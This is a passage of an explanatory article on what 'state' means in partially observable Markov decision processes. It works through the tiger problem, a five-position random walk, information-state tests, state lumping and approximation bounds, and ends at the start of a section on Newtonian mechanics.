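# What "State" Means in a POMDP: Task-Relative Descriptions and the Full Physical State of the World

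## What "state" refers to when an agent cannot see everything

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts on a system whose state it cannot see. The agent must choose its actions using only rewards and observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. The model grew out of control theory and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s. It suits problems such as steering a robot through an office building, deciding when to service a machine, and treating a patient whose disease can be detected only through imperfect tests.

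The person who writes a POMDP decides what its "state" consists of. Although the word can suggest the complete physical condition of the world, the state is usually a few variables, such as a robot's position on a floor plan or a grade of wear for a machine. Physicists and chemists do much the same when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, or a reacting mixture by its concentrations. Whether such a short description counts as a state, and when it stops being good enough, depends on what the description is for, and the parts of the model show why.

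### The parts of the model

The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and joints. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far.

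Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six parts:

- S, a set of states;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, a set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′.

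The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. Without Ω and O, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees s directly.

A state is "Markov" if, once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. Langdon, Song and Niv, in *Uncovering the 'state'*, a review of the concept for neuroscientists, give the example of driving to work. The chance of arriving on time depends on where the driver is now, not on the route taken to get there. But it also depends on the time of day and on road closures, so a state that holds only the location does not have the Markov property, though one that holds all three may. Sutton and Barto accordingly treat the property as a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state", so if the past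 still helps with prediction, the modeller has left something out of the state.

Partial observability makes the agent's side of the problem harder. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing at every corridor junction that looked alike. It could consult its whole history instead, but the history grows at every step. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep a belief state b, a probability distribution over S given the history. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each state s′ is

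b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is the probability of reaching each state after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely and less to the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

A small example illustrates both halves. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival. The other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the agent west, but the agent stays put if the move would take it off the row. At first the agent assigns a probability of one third to each of the three identical squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its beliefs in squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.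 After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though every square it has seen looked the same.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that once the agent has computed it correctly, knowing more about the past would not improve its estimate of the present state or help it earn more reward. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that an agent that does not know T and O cannot compute the belief state, because the update needs both. They use the term "agent state" for whatever summary of the history an agent keeps, updates and acts on, and "information state" for an agent state that passes a test guaranteeing that the agent loses nothing by relying on it.

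### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a toy problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. Listening doesn't move the tiger, but opening either door restarts the problem with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

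S has two members, tiger-left and tiger-right, so a single number b, the probability that the tiger is on the left, expresses the whole belief. It starts at 0.5. Opening a door at that point is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, and listening is plainly better. Suppose the agent then hears a growl on the left. The tiger has not moved, so T changes nothing, and the update gives

b′ = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

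An 85% chance of being right may sound like enough to open the right-hand door. It is not, because 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the left brings the belief to

b″ = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

and opening is now worth about +6.7. Had the second growl come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

With only one step left, opening a door beats listening when the agent's belief that the tiger is on one side exceeds 0.90, the value at which 10b − 100(1 − b) equals −1. When the problem repeats forever with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best plan is to listen until one side leads by two growls. An agent following this plan doesn't need probabilities, only a counter with five settings, from two ahead on the left to two ahead on the right. Twenty growls can occur in more than a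 million different sequences, but only the difference between the left and right counts matters for choosing a door.

How much the agent must remember depends on the tiger, the accuracy of listening, and the agent's objective. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered that accuracy from 0.85 to 0.65, the lead that the agent needed rose from two growls to five, although S still had two members. On the original numbers, an agent that waits for a lead of two listens about 2.7 times per tiger and nets about +4.0. Waiting for a lead of three would net about +5.2 but delay the next tiger. An agent that faced a single tiger, and had no reason to hurry beyond the penalty for listening, should wait for three.

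A real tiger is a body of roughly 10²⁸ atoms, but this model represents it with one binary variable, the side it is on. The model omits the tiger's weight, its hunger, the position of its paws and the air that carries the growl. Treating many detailed states as one in this way is called coarse-graining, or lumping. It does no harm in the tiger problem because Kaelbling and colleagues stipulate that only the tiger's side affects the growls or the rewards.

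A small change to the story breaks the description. Suppose that the misleading growls come from an echo, and that an echo, once present, lasts until the agent opens a door. A single growl is still right 85% of the time, but a second growl comes from the same side as the first whether or not there is an echo. It therefore adds no information, and the belief should stay at 0.85. An agent that keeps to the old plan will open the door expecting +6.7 and get −6.5 on average. The tiger's side no longer has the Markov property, because earlier growls help to predict the next one even for someone who knows where the tiger is. The designer can fix this by adding a binary variable, echo or no echo, which makes four states and still leaves out the atoms.

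### Two readings of S

Kaelbling and colleagues describe S as a set of "states of the world", which can be read in two ways. A state may be a microstate, the complete physical specification of a system at an instant, such as every particle's position and velocity. Or it may be a model state, the variable that a designer wrote into the POMDP, such as which side the tiger is on. A model state need not be a microstate. The mathematics is the same on either reading, because T and O are tables of probabilities in both.

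In reinforcement learning, "state" has other meanings too, some of which describe the agent rather than the world. The tiger problem has an example of each.

| What "state" refers to | In the tiger problem | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The full physical configuration | Every atom of the tiger, the doors and the air | Microstate |
| A simplified fact about the physical situation | Which door the tiger is behind | Model state |
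| A statistic of past observations that suffices for the predictions the agent needs | The probability that the tiger is on the left | Information state; the belief state is one |
| Whatever inside the agent makes it act differently | The setting of its growl counter | Agent state |
| Nothing beyond the observations and actions themselves | The sequence of growls and opened doors | History |

These senses overlap, and the growl counter fits two of them, but they lead to different research problems. If the state is a simplified physical fact, the problem is how to infer it from sensor readings. If it is inside the agent, the problem is how the agent can learn a good one. Someone who recognises only observations and actions may doubt whether a state is necessary.

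The microstate reading is attractive because it is safe. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions and velocities of all the particles, together with the forces, determine everything that follows, so if S is the set of microstates, the Markov property holds automatically. Sensors are physical objects too, so their readings also depend on the microstate. Calling a situation a POMDP therefore assumes nothing about it beyond Newtonian physics, whereas calling it an MDP assumes, often falsely, that the agent can see everything relevant to what happens next.

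But a description that fits every situation cannot help anyone choose between two models of the same situation. The designer of the tiger problem has to decide whether to include an echo, and under the microstate reading the only answer is to include everything. That is impossible in practice, because it would require transition probabilities for 10²⁸ atoms and a belief that assigned a probability to each of their possible arrangements. Exact planning becomes intractable for far smaller models. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Beyond the Markov Property*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, list the classic results: planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among problems for which no efficient general method is known, and planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. They also present the "big world hypothesis", which holds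 that agents in many decision problems are orders of magnitude smaller than their environments. Such an agent could not store the microstate.

Learning suffers too, for a reason that has little to do with computing power. Langdon and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees a green or red light and then, after a delay, a lever. Pressing the lever earns a reward after a green light, and leaving it alone earns one after a red light. When the animal chooses, its state should include the colour of the light, which has already gone out, but not the exact length of the delay, which doesn't affect the reward. An animal that ignored the colour would find the task more random than it is, while one that also tracked the room's temperature might learn accurately but much more slowly. In the extreme case, the animal would treat each microstate as a separate state. Because no two flashes of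 the light are physically identical, it would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned.

Even under the microstate reading, the modeller must decide where the agent ends before specifying the environment. A complete specification of the world would include the computer or brain that selects the actions, so s would already include the action.

### What makes a variable a state

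If physics does not settle the choice of S, most textbooks may not help either. Warren Powell, an operations researcher at Princeton, has complained for years that most of them do not define a state variable. In *What is a state variable?* (2021), a message to a reinforcement-learning mailing list, Powell said he was astonished by how many papers refer to "the state of the system" without explaining what that is. His web page *State variables* collects examples. Richard Bellman's founding text on dynamic programming (1957) introduces "a small set of parameters, the state variables", and Martin Puterman's standard work on MDPs says "At each decision epoch, the system occupies a state." Both use the word they ought to explain. The probabilist Erhan Cinlar answered "that which cannot be defined" when Powell asked him what a state variable was.

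Powell makes an exception for books on optimal control, which commonly define the state as all the information needed at a given time to model the system from then on. He accepts this definition, objecting only that it doesn't specify which information is needed. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* provides his more specific definition, in which a state variable is a function of the history that, combined with any new information from outside, is necessary and sufficient to compute the costs or rewards, the constraints on decisions, and the transition function. If the designer has already fixed the agent's decision rule, the state must also supply the inputs to that rule.

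One of his examples is a price that depends on its last three values:

pₜ₊₁ = θ₀pₜ + θ₁pₜ₋₁ + θ₂pₜ₋₂ + εₜ₊₁

where the θs are fixed weights and ε is random noise. Many people would call pₜ the state and describe the process as history-dependent. For Powell the state is the triple (pₜ, pₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₂), because the next price cannot be computed without all three, and it makes no difference that two of them are old. Another example, which he takes from Puterman, concerns a traveller who crosses a network and wants to minimise the second-highest cost on the route instead of the total. The traveller's current location would be state enough for minimising the total. For this objective it is not, since the traveller must also carry along the two highest costs met so far.

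Powell concludes that every properly modelled problem is Markovian, and he rejects Cinlar's remark that any process can be made Markovian by enlarging its state. Their disagreement seems partly about wording, since both would end up with the same three prices. The word "necessary" in Powell's definition matters more. It excludes variables the model doesn't need, and it rules out the microstate as the state of a price process or a tiger problem. The definition is circular, because the state variables are those that the transition function requires, and the transition function describes how the state variables change. Powell concedes this and thinks it unavoidable. In practice, the modeller starts from the reward and adds variables until every equation has its inputs.

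In reply to Powell's message, the control theorist Aditya Mahajan quoted an older definition from the conclusion of Witsenhausen's *Some Remarks on the Concept of State* (1976). It describes a state as a summary of some data about the past, "known to someone" and "sufficient for some purpose". The someone may be an observer or a controller, and the purpose may be to predict a system's outputs from its inputs or to optimise its behaviour. Dimitri Bertsekas, who has written several textbooks on dynamic programming, wrote to the list that Witsenhausen's definition was exactly right.

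Mahajan wanted one amendment, that the summary be "recursively updatable", meaning that the agent can compute the new summary from the old one and the latest action and observation. The tiger problem shows why. Suppose an agent remembers only its current decision: open left, open right, or keep listening. That is enough to choose the present action. But if the next growl comes from the left, an agent that remembers only "keep listening" cannot tell whether growls from the left are now two ahead of those from the right or level with them. With the counter, the agent could tell, because it can update the count after each growl.

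David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, then asked why the Markov condition was not enough by itself. Under that condition, a state is information that makes statements about earlier times independent of statements about later ones. Poole asked whether Witsenhausen's definition was more than this or less, and the thread ends with that question.

Witsenhausen's notion of state adds at least two things to the Markov condition. First, its "purpose" makes explicit which statements count, which the Markov condition leaves open. The tiger's side is enough if only statements about growls and rewards count, but little short of the microstate will do if statements about anything count. This choice has divided the field. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, trace one tradition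 to Anil Nerode's 1958 work, in which a state has to suffice for predicting outputs from inputs. Their own definition, which they find hinted at in Witsenhausen, requires only that the state suffice for evaluating performance. Second, Witsenhausen asks for a summary from the outset. Subramanian and colleagues note that the full history always qualifies, trivially, as an information state, and a test that the full history passes does not by itself give a reason to compress it.

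The Markov condition also doesn't specify who knows the state. The tiger's side satisfies the condition even though the agent doesn't learn which side that is until it opens a door. In Witsenhausen's sense, the tiger's side is a state for someone behind the doors, but for the agent, which has only growls to go on, the state is its belief about where the tiger is. Powell similarly complains that POMDPs give no clear account of "who knows what", and he prefers to write separate models for the environment and the controller. In his example, the true spread of influenza depends on the temperature now and in the two preceding periods, while a health authority forecasts cases from earlier case counts alone. A student who programs a simulation of both can see that the authority's model omits a variable and is therefore not Markovian, but the authority, whose forecasts fit its data tolerably well,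 cannot. Powell therefore holds both that every properly modelled problem is Markovian and that any model of a real problem may fail to be.

Under Witsenhausen's wording, then, anyone who proposes a state has to specify which data it summarises, who knows them, and for what purpose the summary has to suffice. This applies to a spinning coin or a vessel of gas as much as to a tiger. In the tiger problem, the data are the growls since a door last opened, the agent in the corridor knows them, and the purpose is to choose between listening and opening a door at the stated rewards. A keeper behind the doors can see the tiger and doesn't need a probability. A vet who has to sedate it needs to know its weight, which the agent had no reason to record.

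## A random walk whose state depends on the reward

A vet and an agent in a corridor need different facts about the same tiger because they want different things. We can show this exactly with a smaller system, whose transitions all fit in a short table. A walker stands on one of five positions in a row, numbered −2 to 2. At each step an agent either pulls the walker or lets it drift. A pull moves the walker one position towards 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. If the walker is already at 0, a pull leaves it there. A drifting walker moves one position left or right with equal probability, except that a step off either end leaves it in place.

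The agent can see the walker's position, x. Given x and the action, earlier positions don't improve the prediction of the next one. Whether x is the right state for the agent depends on the reward.

### Three rewards for one walker

Suppose that the agent pays x² at every step, plus 1 whenever it pulls, and that each step of delay multiplies a cost by 0.8. The penalty depends only on the walker's distance from 0, written |x|, and so do the chances of each future distance:

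| Distance now | Distance after a pull | Distance after a drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 for certain | 1 for certain |
| 1 | 0 (probability 0.8) or 1 (0.2) | 0 (0.5) or 2 (0.5) |
| 2 | 1 (0.8) or 2 (0.2) | 1 (0.5) or 2 (0.5) |

The table has three rows instead of five because the two sides mirror each other. A drift from 1 leads to 0 or 2, and a drift from −1 leads to 0 or −2, so the distances and their probabilities are the same. The agent can therefore plan with |x| alone. The best plan is to let the walker drift at 0 and to pull it everywhere else. Writing V for the expected total cost under this plan,

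V(0) = 0.8 V(1)

V(1) = 1 + 1 + 0.8 [0.8 V(0) + 0.2 V(1)]

which gives V(0) ≈ 4.88 and V(1) ≈ 6.10. The same method gives V(2) ≈ 10.60. An agent that also kept track of the side could do no better. Yet |x| is a poor state for other purposes. Someone who knows only that |x| is 1 cannot tell which side of 0 the walker is on, or whether an outward step would take it to 2 or to −2.

Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 at every step the walker spends on the right, where x is positive, and that pulling carries no penalty. The agent now needs the sign of x as well as the distance, because the walker earns 1 at x = 1 and nothing at x = −1. The sign alone is not enough to predict later rewards, because a pull from 1 usually takes the walker off the right-hand side and a pull from 2 never does. Predicting the rewards therefore requires distinguishing all five positions, but the agent can choose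 well by pulling whenever the walker is on the left and letting it drift otherwise.

Under a different reward, even the position x is not enough to choose the best action. Suppose the walk ends after a fixed number of steps, and each position visited has a penalty of x². At the end, the agent incurs only the second-highest of these penalties, plus 1 for each pull. Suppose also that two walkers are at position 1 with one move left. The first has visited 1, 2 and 1, with penalties of 1, 4 and 1. If it drifts, it has an even chance of getting a second 4, so the expected final penalty is 2.5. A pull keeps the second-highest penalty at 1 and adds 1, for a total of 2, so the agent should pull. The second walker has visited 1, 0 and 1, with penalties of 1, 0 and 1. Its second-highest penalty will still be 1 even if it drifts to 2, so the agent should not pull.

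The walker has the same problem as Puterman's traveller, on a smaller network. Puterman used the traveller's problem to argue that Bellman's equation, the standard recursion for planning, fails when the objective is the second-highest cost. In *State variables*, Powell attributes the failure to the choice of state. The recursion works once the state includes everything the objective needs, which for the walker is |x|, the number of steps left and the two highest costs so far.

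### The test for an information state

Each of these verdicts follows from a general test. Let h be the agent's history and z the agent state that it has computed from h. Sinha and Mahajan call z an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and every action a:

- E[reward | h, a] = r(z, a). The agent can work out the expected reward from z and a, and the rest of the history would not change the answer.
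- Pr(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a). The agent can likewise work out the probabilities of the next z from z and a.

With the x² penalty, |x| meets both conditions. With the reward for being on the right, |x| fails the condition on rewards. The sign of x meets the condition on rewards but fails the one on transitions, because the chance of leaving the right-hand side depends on how far out the walker is.

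An agent that acts on an information state loses nothing. More exactly, it can solve the recursion

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) max Q(z′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over the possible next values z′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If it then always takes the action with the highest Q, it does as well as any agent that consults its entire history. Subramanian and Mahajan, in *Approximate information state for partially observed systems* (2019), prove this by working backwards. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, and it depends on the history only through z. One step earlier the agent must also consider what comes next. The value of what comes next depends only on the next z, whose probabilities depend only on the present z and the action. The same argument then applies to the step before that, and so on back to the start. For a problem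 without an end, discounting makes the rewards beyond a distant step negligible.

The belief state, the agent's probability distribution b over the model states, passes the test. The expected reward is Σ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. The probability of each observation also follows from b and a, and the update rule gives the next belief for each observation, so b and a determine the probabilities of the next belief.

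But the belief state may hold more than the agent needs. Suppose the agent can observe x only through a sensor that reports |x|, and the walker starts at 1 with probability 0.7 and at −1 with probability 0.3. Until the walker reaches 0, the belief state records a 0.7 probability that x is positive, but with the x² penalty this probability doesn't affect any decision.

Subramanian and Mahajan give a more practical example. A machine wears through n grades, from best to worst. Its owner can run it or pay to stop and inspect it, and may then repair or replace it. The belief state is a distribution over the n grades. A simpler information state is the machine's grade as it left its last inspection, together with the time since then. This pair also has an advantage for learning, because the owner can compute it, unlike the belief, without knowing how fast the machine wears.

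### Predicting observations is more than control needs

A natural candidate for an information state is a summary that predicts every observation. If the agent can also update the summary from the latest action and observation, the summary meets the condition on transitions, because the probabilities of the next observation then determine those of the next summary. It must separately meet the condition on rewards.

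The walker shows that control does not always require a summary that predicts observations. When the agent sees x and the penalty is x², |x| is an information state, even though it cannot be used to predict whether the next observation will be 2 or −2. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a stricter definition, under which a summary is sufficient only if it preserves the probabilities of both the hidden states and the observations. Such a summary always contains enough information for good decisions, but it must record which side of zero the walker is on, whatever the reward. The definition can also rule out the belief state. Hauskrecht mentions systems with delayed observations or actions, where a belief about the present state omits observations that have not yet arrived and actions that have not yet taken effect.

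*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) ranks these requirements by how demanding they are. A summary that predicts rewards and observations, and that the agent can update, also predicts rewards and what the summary itself will be at the next step. Any summary that predicts these two things also determines the value of each action under optimal behaviour. Neither implication holds in reverse. Belief states meet the most demanding requirement, as do causal states, which group histories that predict the same future.

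Predicting itself is not much of an achievement on its own. A summary that always equals 7 predicts its next value perfectly and is useless. The condition on rewards excludes it, unless the rewards really are the same whatever has happened. Ni and colleagues show that optimal values can take the place of rewards here. If a summary predicts itself and determines the optimal value Q* of each action, the agent can recover the expected reward by subtraction:

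r(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ E[max Q*(z′, a′)]

An agent that learns values and self-prediction together therefore doesn't have to learn a separate model of the rewards.

Most summaries that agents use in practice fail the test. In a 2025 seminar talk at Cornell University, Mahajan listed the latest observation, a window of recent observations, and the contents of a recurrent neural network as things that are not, in general, information states. An agent that relies on one of these may do better by following a timetable of actions or by choosing at random, neither of which can improve on the best fixed rule when the agent has an information state. In an example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent moves along an endless row of numbered cells. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to cell 1. Action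 0 is correct in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and action 1 is correct in all the others. The agent sees only whether its cell is odd or even. Any fixed rule based on that makes a mistake by the third cell, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the best such rule earns a total discounted reward of about 4.0. Because the moves and rewards involve no chance, an agent could follow a timetable that is always correct and earn 10. In another example, an agent with no observations does best by choosing at random, taking one of its two actions about 39% of the time.

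### How much an agent can lump together

The x² penalty made it safe to treat 1 and −1 as one state. Whether a coarser lumping would be safe depends on what it preserves. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate a classification they published in 2006. It covers systems whose state the agent can see, and it has five levels, each coarser than the one before. They compare how two standard methods, planning and Q-learning, perform at each level. Planning solves a recursion like the one above on the lumped states. Q-learning needs no model. It keeps a value estimate for each action in each lumped state, and after every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

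| What the lumping preserves | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under optimal behaviour | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | May be worse | May be worse |

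Their small grid world shows how the lower levels differ. Each state has coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, advance the counter for a fixed penalty, or change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. Changing the colour never helps, but a lumping that preserves the value of every action must keep the colour, because the penalty for changing it depends on it. A lumping that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour and keep X and Y. The best action depends only on X, but a planner that keeps only X arrives at a worse policy.

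A lumping that preserves the best action can still prevent an agent from finding it. If the walker keeps the x² penalty but is no longer penalized for pulling, pulling is the best action everywhere, so a lumping that preserves only the best action can merge all five positions into one. Suppose a Q-learner with this single state learns from the records of an agent that followed the earlier plan, drifting at 0 and pulling elsewhere, with the old penalties for pulling removed. In the long run, that agent drifted only at 0, where the penalty is 0, and pulled only at distance 1, where the penalty is 1. The learner's estimates settle at 0 for drifting and −1 for pulling, so it chooses to drift. A walker that always drifts spends a fifth of its time at each position and incurs an average penalty of 2 per step, while one that always pulls soon reaches 0 and incurs no further penalty.

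The learner has mistaken the effect of where the other agent pulled for an effect of pulling. Its estimates depend on which agent produced the records. If that agent had chosen by coin toss, the two estimates would have been equal. Sinha and Mahajan find the same dependence whenever Q-learning runs on an agent state that isn't an information state. Under suitable conditions the estimates converge, but their limit depends on how the agent behaved while learning. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which compares whole rules of behaviour by their results, can still work on the coarsest lumping. Here it would only have to try "always pull" and "always drift" and see which does better.

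### When a summary is nearly good enough

Few real systems are as symmetrical as the walker. An approximate information state is a summary that meets the two conditions to within stated errors. Let ε be the largest error in the expected reward, and δ the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next summary. Sinha and Mahajan give a bound on what an agent loses if it plans as though the summary were exact:

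loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γ δ ρ(V)]

Here V is the value that the agent computes from its summary, and ρ(V) measures how much V varies. The choice of ρ depends on how one measures δ. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and the true probabilities, ρ(V) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V.

Suppose that the row slopes a little, so that a drifting walker goes right with probability 0.55 and left with probability 0.45. The agent pays x² and 1 per pull, as in the original version, and continues to plan with |x| and even odds. The distance is no longer an information state, since a drift from 1 leads outward more often than a drift from −1. The penalty still depends only on |x|, so ε is 0. Each of the two outcomes of a drift has a probability that is wrong by 0.05, so δ is 0.1. The computed costs run from 4.88 to 10.60, and half the gap is 2.86.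 With γ = 0.8 the bound is

2/0.2 × (0 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 2.86) ≈ 2.3

The true loss is much smaller than the bound. Solving the sloping problem with all five positions changes the best plan only at −2, where drifting is now better than pulling. An agent that relies on |x| incurs a total penalty of 10.60 instead of 10.44 if it starts at −2, and loses nothing if it starts anywhere else. The bound is about fifteen times the worst loss because it allows for a harmful error at every step, while this agent errs only at −2, which it soon leaves and never revisits. The guarantee weakens quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 10 here and would be 200 with γ = 0.99.

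Even a loose bound can be useful if it identifies the right errors to reduce. Sinha and Mahajan report experiments in which researchers trained recurrent networks on grid mazes and added a penalty for ε and δ to the training objective. The penalty significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated mazes, but it made no measurable difference to a method that lets part of the learner see the true state during training.

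*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) sorts histories into a finite set of groups and tightens the 2019 bound of Subramanian and Mahajan. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) study an agent that makes a single best guess at the state and acts as if it were true, which takes far less computation than tracking a whole belief. Their bound on the loss grows with the expected distance between the guess and the true state, taken over the worst-case history. It requires that nearby states have similar penalties and similar futures. The bound also covers guesses at a lumped state, so an agent with a noisy sensor and the x² penalty could estimate the walker's distance and ignore which side it is on.

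Bozkurt and colleagues also identify where the approach fails. An agent that treats its guess as certain will never give up reward to gain information. In the tiger problem, it would open a door at once without listening, for an average reward of −45.

### State as a set of predictions

The summaries so far all describe what has already happened. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines state by what would happen next. It calls a sequence of actions and observations a test, and the prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests that lets the agent work out the prediction for any other test. Because this definition doesn't mention hidden states, someone who recognises only actions and observations can still use it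 to define a state.

Their main example uses nearly the same row of five positions. One action, float, is the walker's drift. The other, reset, puts the system at the right-hand end wherever it was. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at that end. After a reset, the probability that another reset would give 1 depends on how many floats have come between them:

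| Floats since the last reset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reset gives 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The probability keeps falling after every second float, towards 0.2, its value when the system is equally likely to be at any of the five positions. No window of recent observations is enough to predict it exactly, because once the agent has floated for longer than the window, every window is identical but the probability is still changing.

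Two tests are enough, "reset and see 1" and "float and see 0, then reset and see 1". The prediction for the second test is the next entry in the table. A single prediction of 0.5 would leave it unclear whether one float or two had occurred, but the pair of predictions is (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two. The agent therefore always knows its place in the sequence and can compute the next pair.

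That computation is nonlinear, but Littman and colleagues prove their general result for linear representations, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions on the list. A linear representation never needs more tests than there are states in the smallest POMDP that describes the system. The float and reset system needs five tests, the same as its number of positions. A linear representation may have more of an advantage when a system consists of many independent parts, because the number of tests then grows with the sum of the parts' sizes, while the number of joint states grows with their product.

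A list of predictions can include information that control does not need and omit information that it does. If the agent sees x, predicting every test requires knowing which side of zero the walker is on, which is irrelevant to the x² penalty. If the agent sees nothing, every test is trivial and an empty list predicts them all, but the expected penalty still depends on whether the agent has been pulling the walker or letting it drift. Subramanian and Mahajan make the general point that a representation that does not predict rewards is not sufficient for planning. The remedy is to include the rewards among the observations.

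### What extra detail costs

The full position always works as a state for the x² penalty, and with only five positions, an agent gains little by finding |x| instead. In larger problems, excess detail makes planning and learning harder, in different ways.

When the agent cannot see the state, a plan must specify what to do after each possible observation. Hauskrecht counts the plans that an exact planner may have to consider. With A actions, K possible observations and N plans for the remaining steps, there are A × Nᴷ plans that begin one step earlier, because the planner chooses one of the A actions and then attaches one of the N plans to each observation. Suppose the walker is hidden and a noisy sensor gives one of five readings, one for each position. There are 2 plans for one step, 2 × 2⁵ = 64 for two steps, and 2 × 64⁵, about 2.1 billion, for three. If the sensor reports only distance,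 it gives three readings, and the counts are 2, 16 and 8,192. Many of these plans are not the best choice for any belief, so a planner can discard them, but finding all the useful ones is intractable in general.

The work of evaluating the plans grows with the square of the number of states, but exponentially with the number of observations. Adding a sensor that is irrelevant to the reward can therefore increase this work more than adding a few irrelevant states. But the number of states can also grow quickly, because each yes-or-no variable in the description doubles it.

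Bozkurt and colleagues point out that finding a policy guaranteed to be close to optimal is PSPACE-hard, just as exact planning is. An approximate information state offers a guarantee only for problems in which a small summary is nearly sufficient.

Using the whole history as the state is a problem for a learning agent, because it never returns to the same state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when there are infinitely many possible histories, an agent that learns for a finite time can become near-optimal at all of them only if it sorts them into a finite number of states. Three states, one for each distance, are enough for the walker with the x² penalty, however long it walks.

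The smallest state for one reward may be useless for another because of the detail it discards. *Paying Attention to What Matters* (Wolfe, 2010) distinguishes models by how many tasks they can serve. A model for a single task can leave out the most. A general-purpose model usually has to be larger, but an agent can build one before it knows its task. Wolfe concentrates on a compromise, a model that predicts one chosen feature of the environment, such as the amount of water in a glass. The same model can then be used to fill the glass, empty it, or keep it half full. The walker's distance from 0 is such a feature. An agent that has learned how |x| responds to pulling and drifting can reuse that knowledge if the penalty changes from x² to |x|, or if it must now keep the walker as far from 0 as possible. If the reward becomes 1 for every step the walker spends on the right, the agent must start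 recording which side the walker is on.

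## Newtonian mechanics: a tossed coin and a balanced pole

The walker's transitions came from an invented table, but a moving object's transitions follow from Newton's laws. An object's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so the laws determine how its velocity changes but not its initial velocity. A ball one metre above the ground may be going up or coming down, and its next height depends on which. Position alone therefore lacks the Markov property, but position and velocity together have it as long as the force depends only on them and the agent's action. Over a very short time τ, the position changes by velocity × τ and the velocity by acceleration × τ, so each pair determines the next. The state doesn't need to include acceleration because the force already determines it.

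In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system of particles consists of their positions and momenta (mass times velocity). Kalman (1963) generalised from this example in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, defining the state of any system as "the minimal amount of information about the past history" that suffices to predict the past's effect on the future. Powell quotes this definition with approval in *State variables*, but thinks the particle example reflects a common habit of equating "state" with "physical state".

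Kalman's theory is less physical than the example suggests. It treats the forces as inputs, anything an observer can measure directly as an output, and the state as an abstract quantity in between. Any invertible change of coordinates gives an equally good state. For linear systems, Kalman showed that an observer can learn from inputs and outputs only about the part of the system that the inputs can influence and that affects the outputs. The minimal state therefore depends on the choice of inputs and outputs.

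### Three questions about one coin

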